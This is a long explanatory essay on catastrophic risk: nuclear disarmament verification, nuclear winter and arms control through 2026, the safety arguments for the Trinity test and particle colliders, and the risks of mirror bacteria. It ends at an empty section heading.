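Inspectors can watch missiles being cut up, but they can't easily prove that nobody has kept nuclear material back. When the US Department of Energy added up fifty years of plutonium production in 1996, its records and its stock differed by 2.8 tonnes. Most of the difference probably came from poor measurements in the early years. That amount would be enough for 350 bombs at 8 kilograms each, the quantity that international inspectors treat as significant. If the United States can't account for its own plutonium more exactly, foreign inspectors would have trouble doing so.

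Abolitionists reply that the people behind a secret arsenal would be harder to hide than the plutonium. The arsenal would need guards, engineers and commanders, any of whom could talk, as well as a way to deliver the bombs. Schelling concedes that fear of a whistle-blower is the one thing that might stop a government from hiding material. The physicist Joseph Rotblat proposed that disarmament include laws in every country requiring citizens to report violations and protecting those who did.

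Relying on whistleblowers to expose secret nuclear weapons programmes would work better in some countries than in others. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician at Israel's Dimona reactor, revealed details of the Israeli programme to a British newspaper in 1986. Israel imprisoned him for 18 years and kept its weapons. A North Korean technician would have less chance of reaching a newspaper.

South Africa is a more encouraging case. It built six nuclear weapons, dismantled them and joined the NPT in 1991. Inspectors compared its production records with the uranium they found, and reported no evidence that anything was missing. But South Africa had a small programme and a government that wanted to prove it had disarmed. Russia and the United States have had large programmes for decades, and neither government would want to prove it had disarmed unless relations between them improved enormously.

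### How long rearmament would take

The race to rearm that Schelling describes is most dangerous if it takes weeks. The TPNW would lengthen it by requiring states to eliminate their warheads and to eliminate or convert their weapons facilities. A state that had also given up its fissile material would have to produce more before it could build a bomb. That could take months or years, which would give other governments time to notice and respond. However, the treaty protects peaceful nuclear energy, and a country with a civilian enrichment plant would keep a shorter route to a bomb.

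In *The Abolition* (1984), the writer Jonathan Schell argued that the ability to rebuild nuclear weapons could itself prevent cheating on an agreement to abolish them, because a government that broke the agreement would expect its rivals to rearm too. He called this "weaponless deterrence". Schelling considers the same possibility, but points out that a rival might respond by rushing to build a bomb to drop on the cheat's facilities.

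Even on Schelling's account, a disarmed world would clearly give leaders more time to recognize a false alarm. A long-range missile reaches its target in about half an hour, and a leader who believes one is coming may have only minutes to decide how to respond. In a disarmed world, a false alarm would set off preparations to build weapons, and governments would have days or weeks to discover the mistake. Nobody could launch a nuclear missile by accident, since there would be no warheads. Abolition would therefore do most to prevent nuclear use caused by accidents and false alarms, and least to prevent it in a long war between great powers.

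A rearmament race would also begin with a few bombs, whereas a nuclear war today could begin with thousands. Schelling mainly compares how likely nuclear use would be in each world, but the number of weapons matters at least as much for extinction risk.

### Why very small arsenals could be unstable

Governments can't go from thousands of warheads to none overnight, so they would have to pass through very low numbers on the way. Schelling cites *The Instability of Small Numbers Revisited* (2008), by the political scientist Charles Glaser, as one of the few works he knew that questioned the goal of zero.

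Deterrence depends on being able to retaliate after an attack, which is harder with few weapons. Suppose two enemies have ten weapons each, all at known sites, and each weapon has a 90% chance of destroying the one it is aimed at. A surprise attack then has a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of disarming the other side completely. If each has a hundred, the chance falls to about 1 in 38,000. A frightened government might therefore be more tempted to strike first when arsenals are small.

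Cheating also matters more. Ten hidden bombs add 1% to an arsenal of a thousand, but they double an arsenal of ten.

These figures assume the attacker knows where the weapons are. Ten warheads on submarines at sea may be safer from attack than a hundred in fixed silos, so a small arsenal can be stable if its owner can hide it. But hiding weapons makes them harder for inspectors to count. Governments that reduced their arsenals far enough would have to choose between being sure their own weapons would survive and being sure their rivals weren't cheating.

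### Arsenal size, nuclear winter and extinction

Nuclear winter is a greater danger to the world as a whole than nuclear explosions and radiation, which would not be enough to kill everyone. Baum (2014), in *The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies*, writes that even a war with thousands of weapons would release too little radiation to cause extinction. In a nuclear winter, smoke would rise from burning cities, and sunlight would heat the black soot and lift it into the stratosphere, where it would block sunlight for years because no rain would wash it out. Crops would then fail far from the war.

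Xia, Robock and colleagues (2022), in *Global food insecurity and famine*, modelled how the cold would affect crops, livestock and fisheries. They assumed that international food trade would stop. Three of their cases are:

| Weapons used | Soot in the stratosphere | Killed directly | Without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of 15 kilotons | 5 million tonnes | 27 million | 255 million |
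| 500 of 100 kilotons | 47 million tonnes | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 150 million tonnes | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

Estimates of famine deaths from small nuclear wars have varied widely. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* gives an earlier estimate that 100 weapons used on cities could cause a famine that killed over a billion people, about four times the later figure.

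Critics doubt that so much soot would reach the stratosphere. In 2018, Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated a war between India and Pakistan with 100 weapons. In their model, most of the soot stayed low enough for rain to remove it, and the effect on the climate was small. Alan Robock and colleagues replied that the simulation had used a thinly built suburb with too little to burn. Researchers at Lawrence Livermore, another American weapons laboratory, found in 2020 that the outcome depended heavily on the amount of fuel per square metre of city.

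Evidence from real fires is mixed. When Iraqi forces set fire to Kuwait's oil wells in 1991, some scientists predicted widespread cooling, but the smoke stayed low and the effect was local. Smoke from Canadian forest fires in 2017 did rise into the stratosphere and stay there for months, as the theory predicts, but the quantity was tiny compared with the amounts in the table. No modern city has burned after a nuclear attack, so this uncertainty will not be resolved soon.

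Even the worst case in the table leaves more than a billion people alive. Preparing to grow food with little sunlight, such as in the seaweed farms that Jehn and colleagues modelled, could save many others. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament with 169 forecasters, the median superforecaster gave a 4% chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, and a 0.074% chance that they would cause extinction. The nuclear experts' median figures were 8% and 0.55%. Dividing these medians gives a rough estimate that between one in fifty and one in fifteen such catastrophes would end in extinction.

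Arsenal size affects extinction risk mainly through *e*, the chance that nobody survives a global catastrophe. If nuclear winter is real, cutting the world's arsenals to a few hundred weapons would remove the most extreme case, but a war could still cause unprecedented famine. The reduction from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to about 12,000 today has probably made extinction less likely, but Russia and the United States could still fight a war like the one in the last row.

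Deep cuts to nuclear arsenals may provide much of the protection against extinction that abolition would, provided that nobody builds the arsenals up again. Eliminating the last hundred weapons matters far more if the goal is to prevent any nuclear use at all.

### Making possession less dangerous

Risk reduction means leaving the weapons in place but lowering the chance that anyone uses them. The 2010 NPT document contains a commitment to elimination and also lists several risk reduction measures, including lower alert status and protection against accidental use.

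Hotlines let leaders ask what is happening before they act. The United States and the Soviet Union set one up in 1963, after messages had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis. Williams and colleagues asked their participants about a more ambitious version, a communication network that would connect all nuclear-armed states and could withstand a cyber-attack.

Lowering the alert status of nuclear missiles gives people more time before a launch. A country can keep its missiles ready to fire within minutes, or it can store the warheads separately so that a launch takes hours or days. Schelling thought some plans for lowering alert status needed much more study. If a country stores its warheads at a few sites, an enemy can disable its missiles by attacking the sites or the roads between them. If the country starts putting warheads back on missiles during a crisis, the enemy may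 think an attack is coming.

Limits on arsenals cap the damage a nuclear war could do and make each side's forces more predictable. New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, under the treaty's counting rules, and let each inspect the other's bases.

Protection against false alarms and accidents includes better sensors, locks that prevent unauthorised use, and rules that stop officers from relying on a single warning. Rethink Priorities describes two cases that show why such protection is needed. In 1960 an early-warning system indicated with 99.9% certainty that the Soviet Union had launched missiles, after its radar detected the rising moon. In 1961 an American bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. According to a declassified report, one low-voltage switch prevented a catastrophe. Williams and colleagues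 also asked about "failsafe reviews", in which a government would search its own nuclear forces for weaknesses like these.

It is hard to tell how much such measures help, because nobody can count how many wars they have prevented. But governments do act differently when they think the danger has risen. Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) reports that US secretary of state Antony Blinken cited a possible increase in the chance of Russian nuclear use, from 5% to 15%, to explain American caution about sending long-range weapons to Ukraine.

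Many abolitionists accept these measures but object to treating them as enough. They fear that governments will present themselves as responsible owners, keep their weapons forever and claim to have met their disarmament obligations. Melissa Parke, who heads the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, rejects the idea that anyone can manage nuclear arsenals responsibly, according to UA.News' *First nuclear weapons ban treaty review conference opens at UN* (2026). States without nuclear weapons might also ask why they should go without them if it is acceptable for others to have them.

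Risk reduction may be worthwhile even if it makes governments complacent about abolition. Suppose abolition takes 40 years and the risk of nuclear war is 1% a year until then. The chance of war before abolition is 33%. If governments halve the yearly risk, that chance falls to 18%, and complacency would have to delay abolition by another 40 years to bring it back to 33%. A measure that barely lowers the risk could do harm if it gives governments an excuse to stop disarming, because a much shorter delay would outweigh its benefit.

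Halving the risk is not enough if governments intend to keep nuclear weapons indefinitely. They would have to keep lowering it, which a one-time measure such as installing a hotline would not do.

### Disarmament and arms control in 2026

New START expired in February 2026, and the United States and Russia have not replaced it. The president of the UN General Assembly said strategic arsenals were without binding limits for the first time since 1972, UA.News reported. Either country can now put more warheads on its existing missiles without breaking a treaty, and neither has to allow inspections.

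The NPT's members met in New York in April and May and failed to agree on a final document for the third review conference in a row. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), the United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and objected that the text no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities. Goodman's *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (2026) argues that such conferences should not focus on regional issues, because these also caused the deadlocks of 2015 and 2022. But the negotiators had already weakened the text on arms control too, dropping a call for the United States and Russia to negotiate a successor to New START, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026).

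The TPNW's first review conference ran from 30 November to 4 December. By then the treaty had 75 member states, and another 26 states had signed but not ratified it. All nine nuclear-armed states stayed away, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations to ensure* (2026). The members called for an immediate end to reliance on nuclear weapons in military doctrine. As a risk-reduction measure, they also asked the nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control as artificial intelligence enters command and early-warning systems.

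The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) publishes yearly estimates of the world's nuclear arsenals. The figures for January 2026 come from its *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), and those for the year before come from The Korea Herald's *Deployed nuclear warheads rise as NK expands arsenal*.

| Warheads | January 2025 | January 2026 |
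|---|---|---|
| Total | 12,241 | 12,187 |
| Deployed on missiles or at bomber bases | 3,912 | 4,012 |

Russia and the United States own about 86% of the world's nuclear warheads. Between 2,100 and 2,200 deployed warheads are on high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American. The world total fell by 54 last year, only because these two countries dismantled old warheads faster than the nine nuclear-armed states added new ones. At that rate, reaching zero would take about 225 years, but SIPRI expects the total to start rising.

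## Physics experiments with a remote chance of destroying the planet

Physicists have gone ahead at least three times with experiments that some people feared could destroy the Earth: the first nuclear test in 1945, and two particle colliders that started up in 2000 and 2008. Nobody could contain or survive such a disaster, so prevention is the only protection. Not running the experiments would have avoided the risk entirely, but the physicists relied instead on calculations that it was tiny or zero.

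### Could a bomb ignite the air?

Physicists on the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, worried that an explosion could start a fusion reaction that would spread through the whole atmosphere. Air is mostly nitrogen. If the explosion made it hot enough, nitrogen nuclei would fuse and release energy, which might heat the surrounding air until it fused as well.

The reaction can spread only if fusion heats the air faster than the air cools. Very hot air cools quickly because its electrons give off radiation, most of which escapes through the surrounding air. Three of the physicists, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller, compared the two rates, choosing the more dangerous value wherever they were unsure. They found that energy losses "always overcompensate the gains", even under assumptions about how readily nitrogen reacts that they considered extravagant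 (quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*). They also calculated that a bomb would have to heat a ball of air at least 57 metres in radius. Reaching the most worrying temperature would take more than a thousand tonnes of fissile material, even if all of it fissioned and no energy was wasted. The bomb in the first nuclear test, Trinity, contained about six kilograms of plutonium.

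In their 1946 report, written a year after Trinity, the three physicists could not exclude "some other less simple mode of burning", and they called further work highly desirable. The margin of safety narrowed at the highest temperatures, and nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other. Teller had told a colleague in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at the first test than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because the earlier conclusions relied on longer extrapolations from known facts.

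In 1959 the writer Pearl Buck reported an interview with Arthur Compton, one of the Manhattan Project's leaders. She wrote that he would have stopped the test if the chance of global catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower (Kent, 2003, *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*). Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, can't see how anyone could have calculated such a number. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem at Los Alamos, told him through an intermediary that Compton had made it up and that it was "far, far too large". But Compton never corrected the interview, so he may have thought that three in a million was about the most he could accept. With some 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a risk of that size meant an expected loss of about 7,000 lives.

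Governments have since set off more than 2,000 nuclear explosions, the largest about 2,500 times as powerful as Trinity by Baum's figures. Physicists also now understand much better why the air cannot burn in this way. The 1945 calculation was right, but the physicists had to decide without this evidence.

### What people feared from colliders

A collider accelerates two beams of particles to nearly the speed of light and smashes them together. In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which collides gold nuclei. Some people worried that it might create a black hole. According to Johnson's *The Black Hole Case* (2009), the physicist Frank Wilczek replied in *Scientific American* that this was not credible, but added that the collider might produce particles called strangelets. He called a strangelet disaster "not plausible", but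 newspapers reported the possibility, and Brookhaven commissioned a safety review, which Wilczek wrote with three others.

Ordinary nuclei consist of two kinds of quark, up and down. A strangelet would be a lump of matter that also contained many strange quarks, which are heavier. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, list four conditions that would all have to hold for strangelets to be dangerous:

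- strange matter is stable in bulk;
- very small lumps of it last long enough to do harm;
- a collision between heavy nuclei can make such a lump;
- its stable form has a negative electric charge.

A negatively charged strangelet would attract positively charged nuclei, and could absorb them and grow. In *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999) write that once the strangelet weighed about a third of a billionth of a gram, it would sink to the centre of the Earth. It might then consume the whole planet and leave a ball about 100 metres in radius. Jaffe and colleagues thought each of the four conditions unlikely, and knew of no plausible reason to expect either of the last two.

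Another fear was vacuum decay, which Bostrom calls a vacuum phase transition. If empty space is not in its lowest-energy state, a violent enough collision might create a bubble of the lower-energy state, which would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

Black holes became the main worry with the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a more powerful machine at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. The LHC cannot make them under Einstein's theory of gravity, but it might under some theories with extra dimensions of space. Physicists expect a microscopic black hole to evaporate almost at once by giving off Hawking radiation. No experiment had been sensitive enough to detect this radiation directly when *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) assessed the danger.

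### Nature's own collisions

The main evidence for safety comes from cosmic rays, fast particles from space that constantly hit the Earth, the Moon and the stars. Many carry more energy than a collider can supply. Ellis and colleagues calculate that more than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays have struck the Earth with at least the energy of an LHC collision. Each of the LHC's two largest detectors was expected to record about 10¹⁷ collisions in its lifetime. Cosmic rays have therefore produced the equivalent of the LHC's whole programme about a hundred thousand times on the Earth, and about 10³¹ times in the visible universe.

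The argument from past cosmic-ray collisions works best against vacuum decay, because a bubble of decayed vacuum created anywhere within range would already have reached us. Jaffe and colleagues report that about 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions have occurred where their effects could have reached the Earth, compared with 2 × 10¹¹ planned at the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC). They conclude that the chance of RHIC triggering vacuum decay is below 2 in 10³⁶.

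The argument that colliders are safe because the Moon has survived cosmic rays needs further support for strangelets and black holes. Two beams meet head-on in a collider, so new particles may come out almost at rest, whereas those made when a cosmic ray hits the Moon keep moving at high speed. A fast strangelet would probably break up before it could absorb anything, and a fast black hole without electric charge could pass straight through the Earth. The Moon's survival might therefore be weak evidence about the slow particles that a collider could make.

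Dar and colleagues compared collisions in a collider with natural ones in deep space, where two cosmic rays occasionally meet head-on. Any slow strangelets from these natural collisions would drift into the gas that forms new stars, and the stars would later explode. Astronomers see only a few stellar explosions per galaxy in a thousand years, which limits how often collisions can make strangelets. From this limit, Dar and colleagues derive a risk of less than 2 in a billion for each year that RHIC runs. But Jaffe and colleagues point out that the limit fails if strangelets decay before a star forms but last long enough to cause harm on Earth.

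Physicists assessed the danger from black holes by considering white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even fast, uncharged black holes. If cosmic rays made dangerous black holes, these stars would have disappeared long ago, but astronomers still observe them. The argument against danger from strangelets also became stronger once RHIC was running. Its collisions behaved like a furnace at about 1.6 trillion degrees, and Ellis and colleagues compare making a strangelet there to making an ice cube in a furnace. They expected strangelets to be even less likely at the LHC.

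Cosmic rays let physicists check whether a collider is safe without running the risk. This evidence is far better than anything the Trinity physicists had, although it still depends on theory to connect natural collisions with those in a collider.

### Kent's question about the acceptable risk

Kent asked how small the risk of destroying the Earth has to be before an experiment can go ahead. He found that nobody seemed to have examined this seriously. The RHIC physicists had published upper limits on the risk and called them reassuring without comparing them with any standard. Kent multiplied the limits by the world's population, then about 6 billion, to get the expected number of deaths if the true risk equaled each limit.

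| Limit for ten years of RHIC | Highest risk allowed | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Survival of the Moon, most favourable assumptions | 2 in 100 billion | 0.12 |
| Survival of the Moon, most cautious assumptions | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |
| Exploding stars, Earth destroyed quickly | 2 in 100 million | 120 |
| Exploding stars, Earth destroyed slowly | 2 in a million | 12,000 |

Kent argues that no government would have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people. A 2-in-100-million chance of killing everyone has the same expected death toll, and is at least as bad if people are at all averse to risk. De Rújula, one of the physicists who derived that figure as an upper limit on the risk, called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. In the first version of its review, the Brookhaven panel described a limit of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable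 margin of error". After Kent objected, the panel removed such remarks and said that it was not trying to decide what risk was acceptable.

Kent derives a stricter limit from British rules on nuclear waste, which aim to keep the yearly risk of an accident that might kill about five people below one in a million. The world's population is about a billion times larger, so the yearly risk of killing everyone should be a billion times smaller, or below 10⁻¹⁵. Kent lowers the limit to 10⁻²² if future generations also count and humanity would otherwise last a billion years. This further reduction depends on the future being safe. In Thorstad's Simple Model with a 20% risk per century, the whole future is worth only about four centuries of human life, so counting it would barely change the first limit.

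Officials at CERN and Brookhaven had discussed a looser standard, the "asteroid test", under which an artificial extinction risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the risk from large asteroids, about one in a billion per year. Kent replies that a natural danger gives nobody the right to add an avoidable one. A company that killed 10,000 people a year could not excuse itself by pointing out that far more die of natural causes. The test would also become stricter whenever astronomers showed that more asteroids were harmless, even though the collider would be no more dangerous.

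Kent's criticism does not show that RHIC was dangerous. The figures are upper limits, and he accepted that the true risk is zero if current theory is correct. Kent (2000) had already said in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* that the weaknesses he found in these limits did not affect the theoretical case against dangerous strangelets, which the Brookhaven panel considered sufficient on its own. He objected to presenting the limits as sufficient by themselves, and to letting physicists chosen by the laboratory decide how much risk everyone else should bear. He wanted society to agree in advance on how much risk is acceptable, with the participation of experts who had no stake in the experiment.

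### When the safety argument may be wrong

A calculated risk can be tiny and still mislead, because the calculation may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for this. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

P(X|A) is the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound, and it is the only part that a safety report provides. Suppose the report puts it at one in a billion. Suppose also that there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand risk of catastrophe if it is. The total is

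10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶

or about one in a million, a thousand times the reported risk. Almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. If the report had given a risk of 10%, the same possibility would have made hardly any difference.

Such flaws do occur. According to one statistical model, between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 medical research papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. In 1954 American physicists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. The limit from exploding stars took about 30 steps to derive, so a 1-in-10,000 chance of error at each step would give about a 0.3% chance of at least one error.

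The arguments for RHIC also had a gap. They treated the Earth's survival as evidence that such disasters are rare, but even if planets were often destroyed, anyone asking the question would be on one that had survived. Max Tegmark and Bostrom pointed this out in 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years. They corrected for it using the ages of planets, and put the risk below one in a trillion per year. Theorists also later undermined Wilczek's reasons for dismissing the risk from black holes, according to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016).

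Ord and colleagues then applied their formula to the LHC. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths in a population of 6.5 billion, the total risk of catastrophe must stay below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the chance of a flaw in the safety argument is only 1 in 10,000, the risk of catastrophe given a flaw must be below 0.15%. They thought nobody had justified a figure that low, and asked for further study by a group with expertise beyond physics.

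The overall risk depends mostly on P(X|not A), the probability of disaster if the safety argument is flawed, which is also the hardest part to estimate. Even if one of the argument's 30 steps contains an arithmetic error, dangerous strangelets would still have to exist and the collider would still have to make them for a disaster to occur. The table keeps the reported risk at one in a billion and the chance of a flaw at one in a thousand.

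| Risk if the argument is flawed | Total risk | Expected deaths among 6.5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 6,500 |
| 1 in a million | 2 in a billion | 13 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion | 6.5 |

For colliders, the first row is probably much too pessimistic, since several other unlikely things would have to be true as well. But nobody knows which row is right, and that is a good reason to distrust extremely small probabilities. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, a CERN physicist, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Physicists can calculate such a number, but no human argument is reliable enough to justify that much confidence.

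A safety case can be more reliable if it rests on several separate arguments. A black hole made at the LHC would be dangerous only if it failed to evaporate, lost its electric charge, and grew quickly without similar black holes from cosmic rays destroying dense stars. If three independent arguments each had a 1-in-100 chance of failing, the chance of all three failing would be one in a million. The real arguments share some of the same physics, so the gain is smaller.

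### Baum's great downside dilemma

These calculations don't show whether an experiment is worth its risk. Baum calls the decision whether to use a technology that could greatly improve human life but might destroy civilisation a "great downside dilemma". He compares it to playing Russian roulette for a million dollars. Most people would refuse, but someone poor and seriously ill who needed the money to pay for treatment might reasonably accept. Similarly, civilisation might have reason to take a larger gamble when its circumstances are worse.

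In one of Baum's examples, a new technology has a 50% chance of killing everyone, but without it humanity has a 60% chance of dying out from something else. If the technology would remove all the other dangers, using it raises the chance of survival from 40% to 50%. If the other dangers remain, humanity would have to survive both, and the chance falls to 0.5 × 0.4 = 20%. The comparison also assumes that nobody can lower the 60% in a safer way. Baum recommends improving the human condition so that people are less tempted to take such risks.

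Taking a dangerous risk is not always the best choice, even in desperate circumstances. Governments could cool the Earth by spraying particles into the stratosphere, but the particles fall out within about five to ten years. If a war or a pandemic stopped the spraying, temperatures would rise rapidly while people were still struggling with the first disaster. Baum thinks it plausible that civilisation could survive ordinary global warming but not this sudden rise. In that case it might be best not to spray, however painful the warming became.

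Desperate circumstances came closer to justifying the risk for the Trinity test than for the colliders, but that justification had weakened by the time of the test. Compton said that slavery under the Nazis would be better than risking the end of mankind, but Germany had surrendered two months before Trinity. The remaining reason was the hope of ending the war with Japan without an invasion. The colliders offered knowledge, and nobody's survival depended on having it by a particular year. If circumstances affect how much risk is acceptable, a collider should have to meet a much stricter standard than a wartime weapon.

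### Refusing every chance of ruin

Nassim Taleb and co-authors reject this kind of weighing in *The Precautionary Principle* (2014). They argue that ruin differs from other losses because nobody recovers from it, and that small chances of ruin add up when people keep taking them, as the yearly risk of nuclear war does. They apply their principle only to actions whose harm could spread worldwide, and would forbid such an action unless scientists were nearly certain it was safe. In its strictest form, the principle would forbid any activity with any chance of ruin.

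A rule against taking any chance of destroying the planet cannot guide anyone, because every option carries some such chance, including doing nothing. Without a collider, for example, physicists might miss a discovery that would one day save humanity. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) raises a related worry, that a person could block almost anything by claiming a large enough catastrophe. Ord and colleagues address this worry with the example of dropping a pencil. Nobody can prove that dropping it won't destroy the world, but not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, so the two possibilities cancel out.

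This reply works for pencils because nobody can describe how one would cause a catastrophe. Physicists could describe how a strangelet would, so the possibilities don't obviously cancel out for RHIC. But if the rule forbids any act once somebody has imagined how it could cause ruin, Wilczek's remark in a magazine was enough to make RHIC unacceptable, even though it didn't change the collider.

A more workable rule would allow an action that risks ruin only when refusing it would carry a greater risk of ruin. This rule gives a sensible answer in Baum's example of 50% against 60%. However, it lets even the smallest difference in risk outweigh everything else, so a 10⁻³⁰ chance of ruin would be enough to forbid a cure for a painful disease that kills nobody.

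The argument from repetition has little force against a limit like Kent's, because a risk of 10⁻¹⁵ per year would add up to only about one in a million over a billion years. Society would have to set the limit for all such experiments together, because a thousand of them, each just within it, would carry a thousand times the risk. The total would also have to include the chance that the safety argument is wrong, and nobody can show that the total is below 10⁻¹⁵ per year when part of it is a guess about unknown errors.

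Taleb and his co-authors are right that starting a dangerous collider would be a far worse mistake than delaying a safe one, since it would kill everyone, while a five-year delay would lose only five years of results. Kent thought that more theoretical work, perhaps with cautious preliminary experiments, could almost certainly have lowered the upper bounds on RHIC's risk substantially. Avoidance in such a case can be temporary, because physicists can leave the machine off while they look for better evidence.

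## Mirror bacteria and the case for never building them

A mirror bacterium would be a living cell whose molecules were mirror images of the ones in all known life. Nobody has found one in nature or made one in a laboratory, so biologists can't check its safety the way physicists checked that colliders were safe, by pointing to similar collisions that cosmic rays had been causing in nature for billions of years. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), published in *Science*, argues that nobody should make one unless strong evidence emerges that it would be safe. Some of the article's 38 authors had long hoped to build mirror bacteria themselves. Myers, in *Scientists Call for Halt to Creation of Mirror Bacteria*, says that a 299-page technical report by 24 authors accompanied the article.

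### Left-handed and right-handed molecules

A left hand has the same parts as a right hand, but it won't fit a right-hand glove however you turn it. Many molecules also come in two mirror-image forms, a property called chirality. The two forms behave alike except when they interact with other chiral molecules. Carvone, for example, smells of spearmint in one form and caraway in the other, because the receptors in the nose are also chiral.

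Life uses only one form of its main building blocks. DNA and RNA consist of right-handed units, and proteins consist of left-handed amino acids. Some small molecules, such as water, carbon dioxide and the amino acid glycine, are achiral, meaning they are identical to their mirror images.

Chemists can already make mirror-image proteins and strands of mirror DNA thousands of units long. Evolution could not have produced a mirror organism from ordinary life, because it works in small steps and would have had to reverse every large molecule at once. Scientists might build one by learning to assemble an ordinary bacterium from synthetic parts and then repeating the process with mirror parts, or by engineering an ordinary bacterium to make mirror molecules and converting it bit by bit.

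Both are far off. The genome of *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium, has about 4.6 million base pairs, and nobody has yet built even an ordinary bacterium entirely from non-living parts. Adamala and colleagues thought in 2024 that mirror life was at least a decade away. The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* estimates that it would take 10 to 30 years and about half a billion dollars. In January 2025 the British government's chief scientific adviser chaired a meeting of experts. The Government Office for Science's notes of the meeting, *Mirror life* (2025), record some consensus that mirror organisms were at least decades away, although a breakthrough could bring them closer.

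### Finding enough to eat

Most sugars and amino acids in nature have the wrong handedness for a mirror bacterium, so it would have to live largely on achiral nutrients, which have no handedness. Many ordinary bacteria can do this. *E. coli* grows well in a laboratory medium that contains only achiral nutrients. Extending this experimental result to mirror bacteria takes only a small inference, because a mirror *E. coli* would use achiral food exactly as the ordinary one does. The technical report quoted in IFLScience's *Synthetically made mirror bacteria could pose a huge risk to multicellular life* concludes that the two would grow at the same rate on such food.

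Mirror bacteria are less certain to find enough of this food outside the laboratory. Adamala and colleagues think many natural environments, including the bodies of animals, contain enough. The British experts were unsure how well mirror bacteria would grow inside a host, but warned that even a little growth could do harm and that the bacteria might evolve to use nutrients of the opposite handedness. Engineers could also give them genes for digesting ordinary glucose. A photosynthetic mirror bacterium would need no external food source, and the British experts thought it was arguably the greatest threat.

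Slow growth alone would not make mirror bacteria harmless. In *Biological risk from the mirror world*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, one commenter expects ordinary bacteria to outcompete any mirror bacterium, because they would compete for the same achiral food and could eat everything else as well. But a slow-growing population can still expand if few of its members die. Suppose a population of ordinary bacteria doubles every day and viruses and predators kill half of it, so its size stays the same. A mirror population that grows by only 30% a day and loses 10% would increase by 17% a day (1.3 × 0.9 = 1.17) until food ran short. At that rate, it would grow a thousandfold in about six weeks. These figures are invented, and nobody has measured either rate for mirror bacteria.

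### Getting past the immune system

When bacteria enter the body, immune cells recognise them by molecules on their surface, swallow them and cut their proteins into fragments. The cells show these fragments to other immune cells, which help to produce antibodies. The receptors that recognise bacteria and the enzymes that cut up proteins fit molecules of one handedness, so they should work badly on mirror molecules.

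Experiments support part of this, showing that mirror proteins resist cutting and do not reliably trigger antibodies. Indirect evidence also comes from people born without some of the defences that mirror bacteria would probably evade. They often get life-threatening infections from ordinary bacteria, and many do badly even with intensive treatment.

But nobody has exposed an animal to a whole mirror bacterium, and some immune defences may still work. A news article from the American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025) names some antimicrobial peptides and the alternative complement pathway, a chain of blood proteins that can attack microbes without antibodies. It is unclear whether phagocytes, the cells that swallow bacteria, could swallow and kill mirror ones. Phagocytes will swallow plastic beads, so they may not need to recognise molecules of a particular handedness. They kill partly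 with bleach-like chemicals, which should work on mirror bacteria, and partly with enzymes, which may not.

The British experts also pointed out that the wrong handedness would hinder the bacteria as well as the host. Many disease-causing bacteria use proteins that fit parts of human cells, and the mirror versions would not fit. The experts concluded that nobody knew how far this disadvantage would offset the bacteria's ability to evade the immune system. They worried less about mirror viruses, whose handedness would prevent them from using an ordinary cell's machinery to reproduce.

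Adamala and colleagues think mirror bacteria might not need such weapons. Ordinary bacteria regularly leak into the body through small injuries in the skin, gut and lungs, and the immune system usually clears them. If it failed to clear mirror bacteria, they could multiply in internal tissues and kill the host. The British notes compare this to cancer, because the bacteria would take up oxygen, nutrients and space. The outcome depends on whether the remaining defences would kill mirror bacteria faster than the bacteria could grow on the achiral food in the body, and no experiment has shown whether they would.

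### Freedom from natural enemies

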